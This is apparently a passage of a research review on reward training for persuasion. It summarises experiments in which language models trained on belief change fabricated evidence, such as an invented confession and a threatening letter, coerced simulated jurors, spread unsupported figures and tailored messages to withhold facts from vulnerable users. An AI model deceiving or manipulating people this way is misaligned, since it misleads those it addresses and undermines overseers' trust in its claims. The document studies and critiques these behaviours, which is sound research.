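Attempts also increased on harmless facts, the remaining category. In one of the plainly harmful cases, a user said that kidnapping and torturing someone was wrong, and the fine-tuned model replied that it might sometimes be necessary to prevent greater harm. The original model had agreed with the user.

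The increase for conspiracy theories is large, but the reason is unclear. The simulated users always doubted the claim, so a model that had learned to disagree with people would look as if it had learned to promote conspiracy theories. Several of the published examples fit this explanation, because the fine-tuned model begins by saying it disagrees. The researchers could check by including users who already believe the theories. If the model had only become argumentative, it would try to talk those users out of their beliefs.

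The 4% for plainly harmful acts is also small. When Chang and colleagues instead fine-tuned the same model on deliberately evil replies, the figure rose to 82%. They tested only one model, relied on a language model's judgement without checking it against people's, and measured attempts to persuade rather than whether anyone would have changed their mind.

The experiment suggests that a habit of arguing can spread from harmless topics to harmful ones, even when the training examples contain no deliberate deception. It doesn't show what a reward for attitude change would do, because in both fine-tuning runs the model only imitated examples. Choosing replies with a reward model carries less risk of such spread because it doesn't change the chatbot's weights. A developer could use the reward model for a vaccination campaign and switch it off when someone asks the same chatbot about property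 tax.

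## What does reinforcement learning on belief change alone reward, and can penalties correct it?

Reinforcement learning requires results from a very large number of conversations, including fresh ones for each new version of the model. Collecting these from people would be slow and expensive, so researchers usually have a second language model play the recipient. The results then depend on how closely the simulated recipient resembles a person.

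The courtroom experiment by Wei and colleagues is the most detailed study of what a model learns when it is rewarded for belief change alone. The researchers rewarded the prosecutor model only for how much it raised the juror model's probability of conviction. They chose trials because fabrication is hard to identify in an open debate, where someone would have to check, for example, a chatbot's claim that a land tax doubled construction in some city. Each Old Bailey case came with a fixed list of evidence, so a specific new fact that appeared neither on the list nor in the description of the charge was an invention.

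The dataset has 1,221 trials held between 1674 and 1913, and the researchers kept 100 for testing. The prosecutors were two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. The juror was a larger model, either neutral, with a starting probability of 0.5, or stubborn, with a starting probability of 0.1 and an instruction to demand overwhelming proof. Only the prosecutor could see the list of evidence. The researchers told the prosecutor to be honest and told the juror that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true.

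### Which strategies count as misaligned?

Wei and colleagues sorted persuasion into 42 strategies and labelled 11 of them misaligned. Four distort the facts, for example by inventing evidence or misrepresenting real evidence. The other seven are coercive, and include threats, telling the juror what to believe ("belief coercion"), speaking as if with the court's authority, and misstating the burden of proof. The 31 acceptable strategies include logical argument, expert opinion and storytelling.

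Some of these labels are debatable. The acceptable strategies include provoking guilt or fear, rushing people's decisions, and priming them with cues they may not notice. El-Sayed and colleagues' working definition would count some of this as manipulation because it exploits mental shortcuts. Belief coercion is labelled misaligned, yet it includes asserting which verdict the juror ought to reach, which human prosecutors do in almost every closing speech. The number of misaligned strategies is therefore only a rough measure of manipulation. Fabrication is a clearer case, since hardly anyone would defend a prosecutor who invents a witness.

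### What the prosecutors learned

Training made both prosecutors much more persuasive. The stubborn juror started with a 0.1 probability of conviction. Before training, the smaller model raised this by 0.49 on average and the larger model by 0.37. After training, both raised it by an average of 0.86, to about 0.96.

The number of distinct misaligned strategies per trial rose by more than 25%. Fabrication rose much more, from about one invented claim per trial to more than six with the stubborn juror. Qwen3-4B invented at least one claim in 73% of trials after training against the neutral juror, and in nearly all trials after training against the stubborn one.

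In one trial, two men were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. A constable had found the clothes under a bed, and after the trained prosecutor's first speech the juror put the probability of guilt at 0.45. The prosecutor then cited two items that were not in evidence: a handwritten confession that read "I took the clothes. Put them under the bed. Don't tell." and surveillance video from the pub where the men had met. The video could not have existed, because the latest trial in the dataset took place in 1913.

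After the courtroom training, both models also fabricated substantially more in two settings outside the training, and Qwen3-8B's fabrications more than doubled. Wei and colleagues took these settings from earlier research. In one, a seller persuades a buyer to view a house, and in the other, a nutritionist advises a patient who wants more energy.

### Why did fabrication pay?

The setup gave the prosecutor a strong incentive to invent evidence. The lists of true evidence were short, and the stubborn juror asked for more than most of them contained. The juror also could not check claims and had been told to believe them. Once the prosecutor had used its best true evidence, a made-up confession could still raise the reward. Accuracy fell only slightly in the experiments with human participants, where the models could draw on everything they had learned about a political issue and so were much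 less likely to run out of true claims.

This doesn't mean that false evidence persuades better than true evidence. To see which strategies went with success, the researchers analysed 8,800 trials argued by the two models under various instructions. Some cases are easier to win than others, and some instructions work better than others, so they adjusted for both before calculating correlations. For each strategy $k$, they calculated

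$$r_k = \mathrm{Corr}(\tilde{x}_k, \tilde{y})$$

$x_k$ is 1 if the prosecutor used the strategy and 0 if it didn't, and $y$ is the juror's final probability of conviction. The tildes mark values from which the researchers subtracted the typical value for that case and for that combination of model and instructions. A positive $r_k$ means the juror's final probability of conviction tended to be higher than usual when the prosecutor used the strategy.

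Misrepresentation, belief coercion and false information had some of the highest correlations, but logical appeal and anchoring, both on the acceptable list, also had positive correlations. So the reward didn't distinguish acceptable strategies from unacceptable ones, and training could strengthen whichever successful strategies the model found most easily.

These correlations don't show how much each strategy contributed. A speech that invents a witness may also be more forceful in other ways, which would make invention look more effective than it is. Invention could also look less effective than it is, because a prosecutor may be more likely to invent evidence when the juror remains unconvinced, as in the case of the stolen clothes. A better test would change one claim in a speech and keep the rest the same.

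### Did the models know they were making things up?

An invented claim could be a lie, or the model could have lost track of what was on the list. Wei and colleagues collected fabricated claims from the start, middle and end of training and asked the prosecutor models whether each one was true. In one version, they showed the model only the case and its evidence. In the other, they put the model back in the middle of the trial and had the judge ask the question.

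Models from later in training accepted more of the false claims as true, even though claims invented later in training were easier to recognise as false. The models also made more mistakes during a trial than outside it. The researchers conclude that some of the fabrication was hallucination rather than deception.

This is plausible, but the test used only fabricated claims, so a model that had become more likely to answer "true" to everything would also seem worse at recognising fabrications. Including real evidence in the test would have distinguished these explanations. The model was also answering a direct question, so its answers may not show what it represented internally when it wrote the speech.

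### Instructions and good examples wore off

Wei and colleagues first tried telling the prosecutor which strategies it could use. Before any reinforcement learning, a full list of what was permitted and forbidden reduced the number of misaligned strategies it used per trial by 6.2% for the smaller model and 13.8% for the larger one.

They also fine-tuned the models on 614 trials in which a checking model had found no misaligned strategies. The reductions were 19.2% and 27.2% with examples from the prosecutor model itself, and 45.1% and 16.4% with examples from GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger model.

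Most of this improvement disappeared during reinforcement learning, because the reward was still belief change alone. The models trained on GPT-5.4-mini's examples stayed somewhat better than the others, but they also returned to misaligned strategies. In one trial, the prosecutor wrote in its reasoning that it would make no false claims, and then invented a threatening letter. It dated the letter 1 November 1849 and said this was a week before an assault that took place on 3 November.

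### What a penalty changes

The researchers then changed the reward itself by subtracting 0.3 for each kind of misaligned strategy that the checking model found in a trial:

$$r = \mu_3 - \mu_0 + 0.1\, r_f - 0.3 \sum_k x_k$$

The covariance formula from earlier in the report shows when such a penalty should work. Let $x$ be 1 if the prosecutor fabricates anything in a trial and 0 otherwise, and let $p$ be the proportion of trials in which it does. Let $d$ be the difference in average belief change between trials with fabrication and trials without it, and let $\lambda$ be the size of the penalty. Ignoring the other strategies and the format bonus, the covariance between reward and fabrication is

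$$\mathrm{Cov}(r, x) = p(1-p)(d - \lambda)$$

If belief change is 0.2 higher on average when the model fabricates, a penalty of 0.1 leaves the covariance positive, so fabrication still becomes more common. A penalty of 0.3 makes the covariance negative, so fabrication becomes rarer. The factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero if the model fabricates in almost every trial, because there are few honest speeches to compare with the dishonest ones. This may be one reason starting from clean examples helped.

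The table shows the results after 200 training steps with the stubborn juror. All the models had the list of permitted and forbidden strategies.

| Prosecutor and starting point | Fall in misaligned strategies per trial | Rise in belief change |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no examples | 56.7% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, no examples | 55.3% | 26.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, GPT-5.4-mini's examples | 72.1% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, GPT-5.4-mini's examples | 60.5% | 48.5% |

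Without the penalty or the list of strategies, belief change had risen by about 76% for the smaller model and 132% for the larger one. The penalty therefore made the models considerably less persuasive, but they were still more persuasive than before training. In the stolen clothes case, a prosecutor trained with the penalty relied on the real evidence, such as the discovery under the bed and the men's denials. The juror's probability rose to 0.82 after two speeches.

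Some of the drop in persuasion is appropriate, because some Old Bailey cases were presumably weak, and an honest account of a weak case shouldn't convince a sceptical juror. A prosecutor that raises the average probability of guilt to 0.96 must be winning nearly every case. The fair comparison would be with the best honest argument in each case, but nobody has measured how persuasive that would be.

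The penalised reward still depends directly on belief change, so its selection specificity remains high. Adding a limit on the means of persuasion was enough to cut misaligned strategies by more than half. A developer who wants a persuasive model can therefore reward persuasion while limiting the means the model uses.

One weakness of the penalty is that it counts each kind of strategy only once, so the first invented witness adds 0.3 to the penalty and five more add nothing. The penalty also worked better on coercion than on distortion. A model can easily drop a phrase like "I urge you to update your belief" without changing the rest of its argument, but if the argument depends on an invented confession, the model has to find other support for it.

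The penalty also works only if the checking model detects the misconduct. Human reviewers agreed with 95% of its verdicts on 30 trials, some of them argued by penalised models. This is encouraging, but the sample was small and the reviewers saw the model's verdicts before giving their own. The checking model was also used both to apply the penalty and to measure the improvement, so if a prosecutor had learned to hide some misconduct from it, the measured improvement would be overstated.

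Finally, Wei and colleagues kept the reward for belief change and added separate training to help the prosecutor tell real evidence from fabrications. The models became almost perfect at this, but used about as many misaligned strategies as before. The penalty, by contrast, reduced misconduct without making the models much better at recognising false claims. So confusion about the evidence probably wasn't the main reason the models kept fabricating. They could recognise false claims and still use them, because those claims still earned a reward.

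More frequent rewards wouldn't necessarily help either. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes a method that checks a simulated recipient's beliefs during the conversation and rewards the persuader for progress. It produced more persuasive models than an outcome-only reward did. These process rewards measure changes in the recipient's beliefs, so by themselves they don't limit how the persuader causes those changes.

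### Penalising false beliefs instead of forbidden strategies

A list of forbidden strategies can miss a seller who misleads a buyer without saying anything false. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, avoid this problem by measuring what the listener ends up believing. They score a conversation by

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\lVert \phi - b_n \rVert_1 - \lVert \phi - b_0 \rVert_1\right)$$

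Here $\phi$ records whether each fact is true (1) or false (0), $b_0$ and $b_n$ are the listener's beliefs before and after the conversation, and $n$ is the number of messages the speaker sent. Each expression in double bars is the total distance between the listener's beliefs and the truth. Suppose a house has no garage, and the buyer initially thinks there is a 50% chance of one. The buyer ends up 0.4 further from the truth if the seller's hints raise this to 90%, and 0.4 closer if the seller admits there is no garage and it drops to 10%.

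This measure, which the researchers call belief misalignment, matched human judgements of deception better than the four alternatives they tested. Its correlation with ratings by 20 people was 0.79, compared with 0.58 to 0.74 for the others. One alternative measured only how far the listener's beliefs moved, so, much like an outcome-only reward, it did not distinguish a helpful correction from a successful lie.

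The researchers used the measure to train Llama 3.1 8B as a house seller. On a scale from 0 to 1, the instruction-tuned model scored 0.49 for misalignment, and the version trained by reinforcement learning to keep misalignment low scored 0.11, a reduction of 77.6%. Abdulhai and colleagues say the improvement came without a significant sacrifice in performance, but the average task reward fell by about a quarter, from 0.53 to 0.40.

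It isn't clear that honesty caused this fall. A version trained only to maximise the task reward also scored 0.40, below the 0.52 of the model it started from, so the training itself may have gone wrong. A version that imitated a filtered set of conversations kept a task reward of 0.52 and had a misalignment score of 0.25. The scores also varied a lot between conversations. The experiment is good evidence that a reward can reduce false beliefs in a simulated buyer, but weak evidence of how much doing so lowers the task reward.

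The measure is also hard to apply outside such settings because it needs a list of true facts. Such a list can include whether a house has a garage, but not how far our user ought to favour a land tax. A developer who checked the factual claims in the land-tax reply would find nothing wrong with them. The reply's failure to mention pensioners would count against it only if the list covered their situation and the user came away with a false belief about it. The measure can also miss coercion, since a person can be bullied into believing something true.

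### Could a model learn to persuade by choosing what to reveal?

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) gives a more favourable account of training on belief change. It starts from Bayesian persuasion, a theory by the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow in which a sender influences a receiver by deciding what information to provide. The receiver knows how the sender decides, and she updates her beliefs correctly.

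A trial shows how this can work without lies. Suppose 10 of 100 defendants are guilty, and a juror convicts whenever the probability of guilt reaches 50%. She would convict nobody without evidence, and only the 10 guilty defendants with a perfect test. But the prosecutor commits to a less accurate test, which incriminates every guilty defendant and one in nine innocent ones. It incriminates 20 people, half of them guilty, so the juror convicts all 20. That is twice as many convictions as the perfect test would produce, even though the juror knows exactly how the test works.

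However, this doesn't change the juror's average belief. It is 50% for 20 defendants and zero for the other 80, which averages to the original 10%. Under the theory, the average stays the same for any receiver who updates correctly from an accurate starting point. In the courtroom experiment, the stubborn juror's average belief rose from 10% to about 96%. Either 10% was far too low for these defendants, or the juror was trusting a prosecutor that a rational juror would have learned to doubt. Wei and colleagues told the juror to follow Bayes' rule, but they don't assume it did.

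Cheng and You trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, to argue for claims from online debates and other collections. The reward was again outcome-only, based on how far the receiver model moved towards a claim on a seven-point scale. The table shows how far receivers moved on average over three rounds of argument, before and after the persuader was trained with one of the two methods they tried. The persuader trained only against the Llama receiver.

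| Receiver model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 1.34 | 1.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.80 | 0.86 |

Cheng and You say the trained model learned to include more information and to state its claims with confidence closer to what the evidence supports. If so, a reward for belief change can also improve how a model argues. But they support their account with example conversations, not a count of accurate and inaccurate claims. In a separate analysis that used a language model, evidence and credibility were among the most common strategies. That analysis could easily have counted an invented statistic as evidence, because the debates had no fixed list of facts to check it against.

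The two studies therefore don't contradict each other. The trained persuader may have presented real information better, made up more information, or both. Its training also had a much smaller effect than the courtroom training did. The courtroom results are more informative about misconduct because the researchers could check each claim against a list.

### How much does a simulated juror resemble a person?

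The table from Cheng and You also shows that the choice of receiver affected the result far more than training did. Before training, the same persuader moved the Mistral model more than six times as far as the Llama model.

Language models can also be easy to talk out of correct answers. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) reports that when GPT-4o answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects and then faced three rounds of misleading argument, the share it answered correctly fell by about half, from 56% to 27%. A persuader trained to change the beliefs of such a model has little need for good arguments.

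Human and simulated recipients may reward different tactics too. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compares models' reactions to single arguments with records of whether the same arguments had changed people's minds. For every model tested, the reactions agreed only slightly with the human results. The models' reactions depended more than people's did on signs of credibility and staying on topic, and less on novelty and emotional engagement.

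This could bias the courtroom results in both directions. Invented experts and documents are signs of credibility, so they may have worked better on the juror model than they would on people. Announcing that the probability of guilt is now 98% may also work unusually well on a juror asked for a number. But if models respond less to emotion, a model trained against them could learn to use less emotional pressure than it would if trained on people.

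Some of the results don't depend on one particular juror. When Wei and colleagues replaced the juror with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model from another company, the remedies compared with each other in much the same way. Cheng and You found gains against receivers that weren't used in training. But both checks used language models, which may share weaknesses that people don't have.

Cheng and You recruited 45 people to read 149 conversations and judge the receiver's decisions. They report that its changes of mind were significantly reasonable in both direction and size. But these people were judging someone else's reaction, and they could find it reasonable for a juror to believe a confession without noticing that the confession was fake. A stronger check would have people act as jurors for prosecutors trained with and without the penalty, and give half of the jurors the list of evidence. This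 would show how much of the gain from fabrication depends on the juror being unable to look anything up.

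## What does tailoring the training to an audience add?

The prosecutors in the courtroom experiment learned what worked on one simulated juror. A developer might instead want a model that adapts its arguments to its audience, for example by telling a pensioner and a young tenant different things about the land tax. Researchers call several methods of doing this "personalisation", but only some of them change what training selects for.

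### Four kinds of personalisation

The simplest way to tailor a model's messages to a user is to put facts about them in the prompt. This involves no training, so it can't change what training selects for, although the model may still use the facts.

A developer can also fine-tune a model on persuasive conversations that come with information about the person being persuaded. This may teach the model to use that information, but the model is only imitating examples, and the developer can choose them by the same standard as before.

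A personalised reward model takes the user's profile as an input, so the same reply can score high for a tenant and low for a pensioner.

Finally, a developer can give the persuader a prediction of the recipient's beliefs while it trains by reinforcement learning. The reward can stay exactly the same, but training still selects for something new. To see why, split the effect of a reply $y$ on a person $u$ into two parts:

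$$e(y, u) = g(y) + h(y, u)$$

Here $g$ is the reply's average effect across people, and $h$ is how much better or worse it works on this person. If no part of the system has information about the person, $h$ averages to zero over many conversations, and training can only increase $g$. If the reward model or the persuader has this information, training can also increase $h$.

The distinction is less sharp in practice, because people reveal a lot about themselves in conversation. Even the general reward model of Hackenburg and colleagues scored each reply with the conversation so far as input. Experiments on personalisation therefore mostly measure what a profile adds to what the person has already written.

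### A small gain in the UK experiments

Hackenburg and colleagues tried three of these methods. In their first experiment, they added the participant's opinion score and written explanation to the prompt. In the second, they fine-tuned models on conversations, about half of which included personal information. In the second and third, they used a personalised reward model. For the fine-tuning and the reward model, the information also included details such as political knowledge, trust in AI and how important the person thought the issue was. The researchers chose at random whether to give the reward model a participant's profile, so they could compare the same model with and without it.

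Across all three methods, personalisation added an average of 0.43 points to a baseline effect of 8.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. No method added more than 1 point in any experiment. By comparison, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version.

Hackenburg and colleagues take this as support for theories that people respond to the same messages in similar ways. If $h$ is close to zero for everyone, a profile helps little. But the reward model results are weak evidence of this, because choosing among a dozen or so replies didn't add much persuasion to begin with.

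Tailoring could add less than 1 point even if people differ greatly in how replies affect them. Suppose that half of the variance in replies' effects were specific to the person. By the earlier calculation, a general reward model could then have a correlation of at most 0.71 with the effect on any one person. A profile that removed this limit would multiply the gain from selection by about 1.41. The reward model added 2.32 points to the Llama models and 0.63 to the models with a company's full training, so the profile would add only about 0.96 and 0.26 points more.

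Putting information about a person in the prompt is a better test of how much people differ, since the model can write a new reply for each person instead of choosing from a list. That also added less than a point. However, a model may fail to make good use of helpful information about someone.

### GPT-4 with personal data

A study of online debates seemed to show a much larger benefit. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) assigned 900 people in the US to debate either GPT-4 or another person. In some debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers told GPT-4 to use these facts to make its arguments more convincing.

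Participants who debated GPT-4 when it had their personal data had 81.2% higher odds of ending up in greater agreement with their opponent than those who debated a human without such data. If half of the people who debated a human ended up above some point on the agreement scale, about 64% of those who debated GPT-4 with the data would.

This figure combines the effect of personal data with the effect of debating GPT-4 instead of a human. Without the data, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.9%, which wasn't statistically significant. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives about 1.49, so the data raised the odds by about 49%. The original article reported this difference as significant (p = 0.04) because of a calculation error. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, give the correct value as p = 0.07 and say they can't conclude from this comparison that personalisation helps GPT-4.

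The two studies also differ in other ways that make their headline results hard to compare.

| | UK experiments | US debates |
|---|---|---|
| Personal information | Opinion and reasons for it, plus nine other facts in two of the methods | Six demographic facts |
| The model's part | A conversation of about nine minutes on average | One or two sentences in each of three stages |
| Outcome | Agreement on a 0–100 scale | Odds of higher agreement on a five-point scale |
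| Baseline | The same kind of model without the information | A human opponent without the information |
| Headline result | +0.43 points | +81.2% in the odds |

Participants in the US debates also had to argue for a side researchers assigned at random. In every condition except GPT-4 with personal data, people tended to move towards the side they had argued for. GPT-4 therefore had to counter the effect of people's own arguments, which wasn't the case in the UK. Personal data might also be more useful when the model writes only a sentence or two, because it has to pick a single argument.

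When compared against the same baseline, the studies don't contradict each other. The confidence interval for the effect of personal data in the US debates runs from −2.9% to +127.6%. If UK opinions had a standard deviation of 15 to 25 points, a 0.43-point gain would raise the odds by roughly 3 to 5%, which is within this interval. The UK estimate is far more precise and is the better guide to the average benefit of a profile.

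Earlier results were also mixed. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the debate study, describes one experiment that found no significant benefit from tailoring political messages, one that found a slight benefit, and one that found tailored messages significantly more influential.

### Teaching a persuader to anticipate objections

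These experiments gave models fixed facts about a person. Han, Liu and You (2026), in *ToMAP* (Theory of Mind Augmented Persuader), trained a persuader to use predictions about what the recipient was thinking during the conversation. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe.

The persuader was a small, 3-billion-parameter language model, and another language model played the recipient. Before arguing for a claim, the persuader listed reasons why someone might reject it. A separate predictor then read the conversation and estimated how strongly the recipient agreed with three of these objections. In an example about the US vice presidency, the estimates were 7, 4 and 8 out of 8. The persuader's prompt included the objections and estimates, so it could focus on an objection the recipient held less firmly.

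To calculate the reward, the researchers asked the recipient how far it agreed with the claim $Q$ and with its opposite $\neg Q$, each on a scale from 0 to 4. They combined the two answers into a score between 0 and 1:

$$S = 0.5 + \frac{s_Q - s_{\neg Q}}{8}$$

If the score rose from $S_0$ to $S_1$ after the persuader's argument and the recipient's response, the main part of the reward was

$$r = \frac{S_1 - S_0}{1 - S_0}$$

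If the score fell, the researchers divided by $S_0$ instead. A rise from 0.25 to 0.5 earns 0.33, while a rise from 0.75 to 1 earns the maximum of 1, so the same increase earns more when the recipient is already mostly convinced. The researchers also gave small rewards for correct formatting and small penalties for repetition and excessive length. They told the persuader not to use unverified information, but the reward did not penalize doing so.

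The comparison was an ordinary persuader trained on the same reward but without the predictions. The table shows how far each persuader moved recipients over three rounds, on a 100-point version of the score, averaged over three collections of topics.

| Persuader | Recipient | Ordinary training | ToMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | The model used in training | 14.7 | 19.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Two other models | 14.5 | 16.6 |
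| Llama 3.2 3B | The model used in training | 19.0 | 23.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Two other models | 23.1 | 24.6 |

ToMAP helped most against the recipient it had trained with. The researchers had also used that model's answers to train the predictor. Against one of the unfamiliar recipients, the Qwen version of ToMAP did worse than ordinary training on all three collections. Han, Liu and You report an overall gain of 26% over ordinary training, but the averages in their results give gains of 20% for Qwen and 12% for Llama.

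The benefit came from knowing which objections the recipient held. A Qwen version trained with the objections but no estimates moved the familiar recipient by 11.9 points, less than ordinary training did. Replacing the estimates with the recipient's real answers raised the result only from 19.2 to 19.4 points.

The predictions also didn't help the small Qwen model before it was trained with them. Its average effect on the familiar recipient was 8.4 points without them and 8.2 with them. Larger models such as GPT-4o did somewhat better with the predictions, but GPT-4o gained slightly more from an instruction to think for longer. The limited benefit without training may partly explain why adding personal information to prompts had so little effect in the UK, and it suggests that training could get more out of the same information. But the ToMAP experiment didn't test persuasion on people. People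 read 100 of the conversations and could usually tell what the recipient had come to think, which doesn't show that the arguments would have convinced them.

### Finding a person's reasons or weaknesses

A gain of 0.43 points is small, but Hackenburg and colleagues argue that small effects can matter when a system talks to very many people. Tailoring also raises a moral worry, whatever the size of the average effect, because a model can use what it knows about someone in very different ways.

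Suppose our user is a pensioner with a small income whose house stands on expensive land. A model that knows this could explain that she can postpone the tax until the house is sold, if the city's plan allows it. She needs to know this, and a general reply would probably leave it out. Good doctors and teachers tailor their explanations in the same way. But the model might also know that she gives in when people seem disappointed in her, and tell her that only selfish homeowners oppose the tax. If both replies change her attitude by the same amount, a reward for attitude change treats them as equally good.

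Tailoring can also determine who is told an important fact. Suppose 10% of users are pensioners in her position. Mentioning their problem makes the reply seem fairer to other users and moves those users 1 point further, but moves the pensioners 4 points less. A model that can't tell users apart does best by mentioning the problem to everyone, for an average gain of $0.9 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 4 = 0.5$ points. A model that can recognise the pensioners does best by mentioning it to everyone except them, for an average gain of 0.9 points.

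With these made-up numbers, tailoring adds only 0.4 points on average, about as much as in the UK experiments. Yet the people who most need the information are now the only ones who don't get it. Han, Liu and You recommend telling users when an AI is persuading them and letting them opt out, but the pensioner still wouldn't see the model's messages to other people.

Tailoring doesn't always make things worse for her. If mentioning the problem moved other users by only 0.2 points, a model that couldn't tell users apart would hide it from everyone, including her.

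A good test of whether a model may use personal facts about her is whether the reply would still persuade her if she knew how the model had used them. The explanation about postponing the tax would probably pass, but the omission would probably fail because she would ask what had been left out. This test is better than a rule that allows only facts that bear on the question, such as her income, and excludes others, such as her fear of disappointing people. That rule would forbid the remark about selfish homeowners, but it would still allow the model to use her income to decide what to hide.

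The kind of information a model has about its audience may affect what it learns. ToMAP's persuader had estimates of the recipient's opinions. GPT-4o judged that this persuader looked for common ground and answered likely objections more often than the untrained model did, and relied less on rhetoric and social pressure. The chatbot of Williams and colleagues had descriptions of users' characters, and it learned to target the 2% of users who were exploitable. The two models were also trained with different rewards, so the comparison is only suggestive.

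In *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation*, Zeng et al. (2026) give their persuader a prediction of the recipient's personality, though personality has little to do with whether a charity deserves a donation. They reward the persuader for progress towards a donation and penalize it when the recipient changes their mind. The persuader could avoid that penalty by giving good reasons that the recipient continues to accept, or by learning which personality traits make it hard for people to back out.

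### Is tailoring the far end of one scale?

Tailoring is better treated as separate from how directly training rewards persuasion, because a developer can combine it with almost any reward. Williams and colleagues' chatbot tailored its replies to users although it was rewarded for approval. The courtroom prosecutors were rewarded for belief change but had no profile of the juror. ToMAP and its ordinary counterpart had the same reward, so tailoring changed how well the persuader could earn that reward without changing how directly the reward depended on persuasion.

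A developer can also measure persuasion more closely without giving the persuader a profile. For example, the method in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* rewards progress during the conversation.

Information about a user can raise the correlation between the reward and a reply's effect on her. In the formulas for how much persuasion training produces, this looks the same as a move along the original scale. But that information only helps the reward model predict its target more accurately, whatever the target is. A developer could use the same information to predict whether she would find the land-tax reply clear.

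## Does misconduct rise step by step with the specificity of the reward?

Leaving tailoring aside, approval, engagement and attitude-change training form a rough order of increasing selection specificity. On the graded view, taint increases along this order, and we might naturally expect misconduct to increase too. If so, at equal selection strength, a model trained on attitude change would invent evidence or pressure people more often than one trained on engagement, and much more often than one trained on approval.

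The graded view is about what a message inherits from training, so it doesn't strictly imply that misconduct rises step by step with the specificity of the reward. The copies of the land-tax reply could differ in taint even if the models that wrote them misbehaved equally often. A steady rise in misconduct is also compatible with the no-inheritance view, as long as each bad message is bad because of what it contains.

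How models behave is still evidence about the graded view, because part of the view's appeal is the assumption that rewarding a model for changing minds pushes it towards whatever works, including lies. If more specific rewards didn't do this, there would be less reason to hold the view.

### Sales, votes and likes

El and Zou (2025) come closest to a direct comparison in *Moloch's Bargain*, because they used the same training methods with three rewards. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write sales pitches for electronics, speeches for election candidates, and social-media posts about news articles. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the source material.

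The model wrote two messages for each product, candidate or article. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 people with different biographies, who chose the product they would buy, the candidate they would vote for, or the post they would "like". The researchers trained the model to imitate the message most of them chose. In a version called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the simulated people thought of the messages.

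GPT-4o then looked for misconduct in messages about 1,024 new products, candidates or articles per task. The table shows how often it found misconduct before and after training with text feedback.

| Reward | Misconduct | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | Deceptive or unfair sales pitch | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Votes | Numbers not in the source | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
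| Votes | Populist language | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Likes | Numbers not in the source | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Likes | Encouraging unsafe acts | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |

El and Zou call unsupported numbers disinformation. One trained model wrote that a bombing had killed 80 people when the article said at least 78. But their check would also flag a correct figure that the model had learned elsewhere. Populist language is an even looser measure of misconduct, since it includes phrases such as "fight for the people" that many honest politicians use.

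The percentage changes can make the results look more dramatic than they are. Disinformation in Qwen's posts rose by 189%, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. That is a clear increase, but over 95% of the posts still contained none. Qwen's deceptive sales pitches rose by 40%, but only from about 9 to 13, a difference that chance could easily produce. Disinformation in Llama's posts fell by 29%, from about 80 posts to 57.

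The abstract also pairs gains and harms from different models. It reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the Llama model with the 6.3% sales gain had only a 5.7% rise in deceptive marketing. The 14.0% rise came from the text-feedback version, which had a 5.9% sales gain. These "sales" figures measure how far a model's share of choices rose above 50% in head-to-head comparisons with the untrained model.

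### The rewards don't line up

Of these rewards, likes seem to depend least on persuasion. People can like a post because it is funny or moving, but they usually need some persuading to buy something or vote for someone. It isn't obvious whether purchases or votes depend more on persuasion. If misconduct rose with specificity, training for likes should have done the least harm.

The fairest comparison is between votes and likes, because GPT-4o checked for unsupported numbers in both tasks. For Qwen, the rate rose by 1.5 percentage points with votes and 3.1 with likes, the opposite of the order expected under the graded view. For Llama, it rose by 1.3 points with votes and fell by 2.3 with likes, which fits the expected order. The two models had the same rewards and training method, so specificity can't explain why they differed.

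The pattern changed again when El and Zou described the simulated people only by age, sex, education, income, and whether they lived in a city. Unsupported numbers barely changed in Llama's speeches and posts, but the share of its sales pitches that were deceptive rose from 2.44% to 3.58%. The share of Qwen's posts with unsupported numbers still rose, from 2.70% to 4.79%.

Success in training doesn't explain the pattern well either. El and Zou report a strong positive correlation between performance and misconduct in 8 of 10 combinations of model and measure, but each correlation is based on at most three points, from the untrained model and its two trained versions. Rejection fine-tuning, the training method without text feedback, raised the share of Qwen's sales pitches that were deceptive from 0.91% to 1.43%, while increasing its share of sales choices by only 0.08 points.

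The rewards may also have differed less than their names suggest, because all three measured which wording people preferred, not whether their opinions changed. Both messages in each comparison were about the same product, candidate or article, so a simulated voter could pick the better speech without thinking any better of the candidate.

One result carried over to human participants, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions to the untrained model's in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. But this tested persuasion in only one task, and El and Zou point out that real users might know enough to punish invented claims. The experiment is good evidence that competing for an audience can increase misconduct, but it provides no evidence that misconduct rises steadily as the reward becomes more specific.

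### Two versions of GPT-4o

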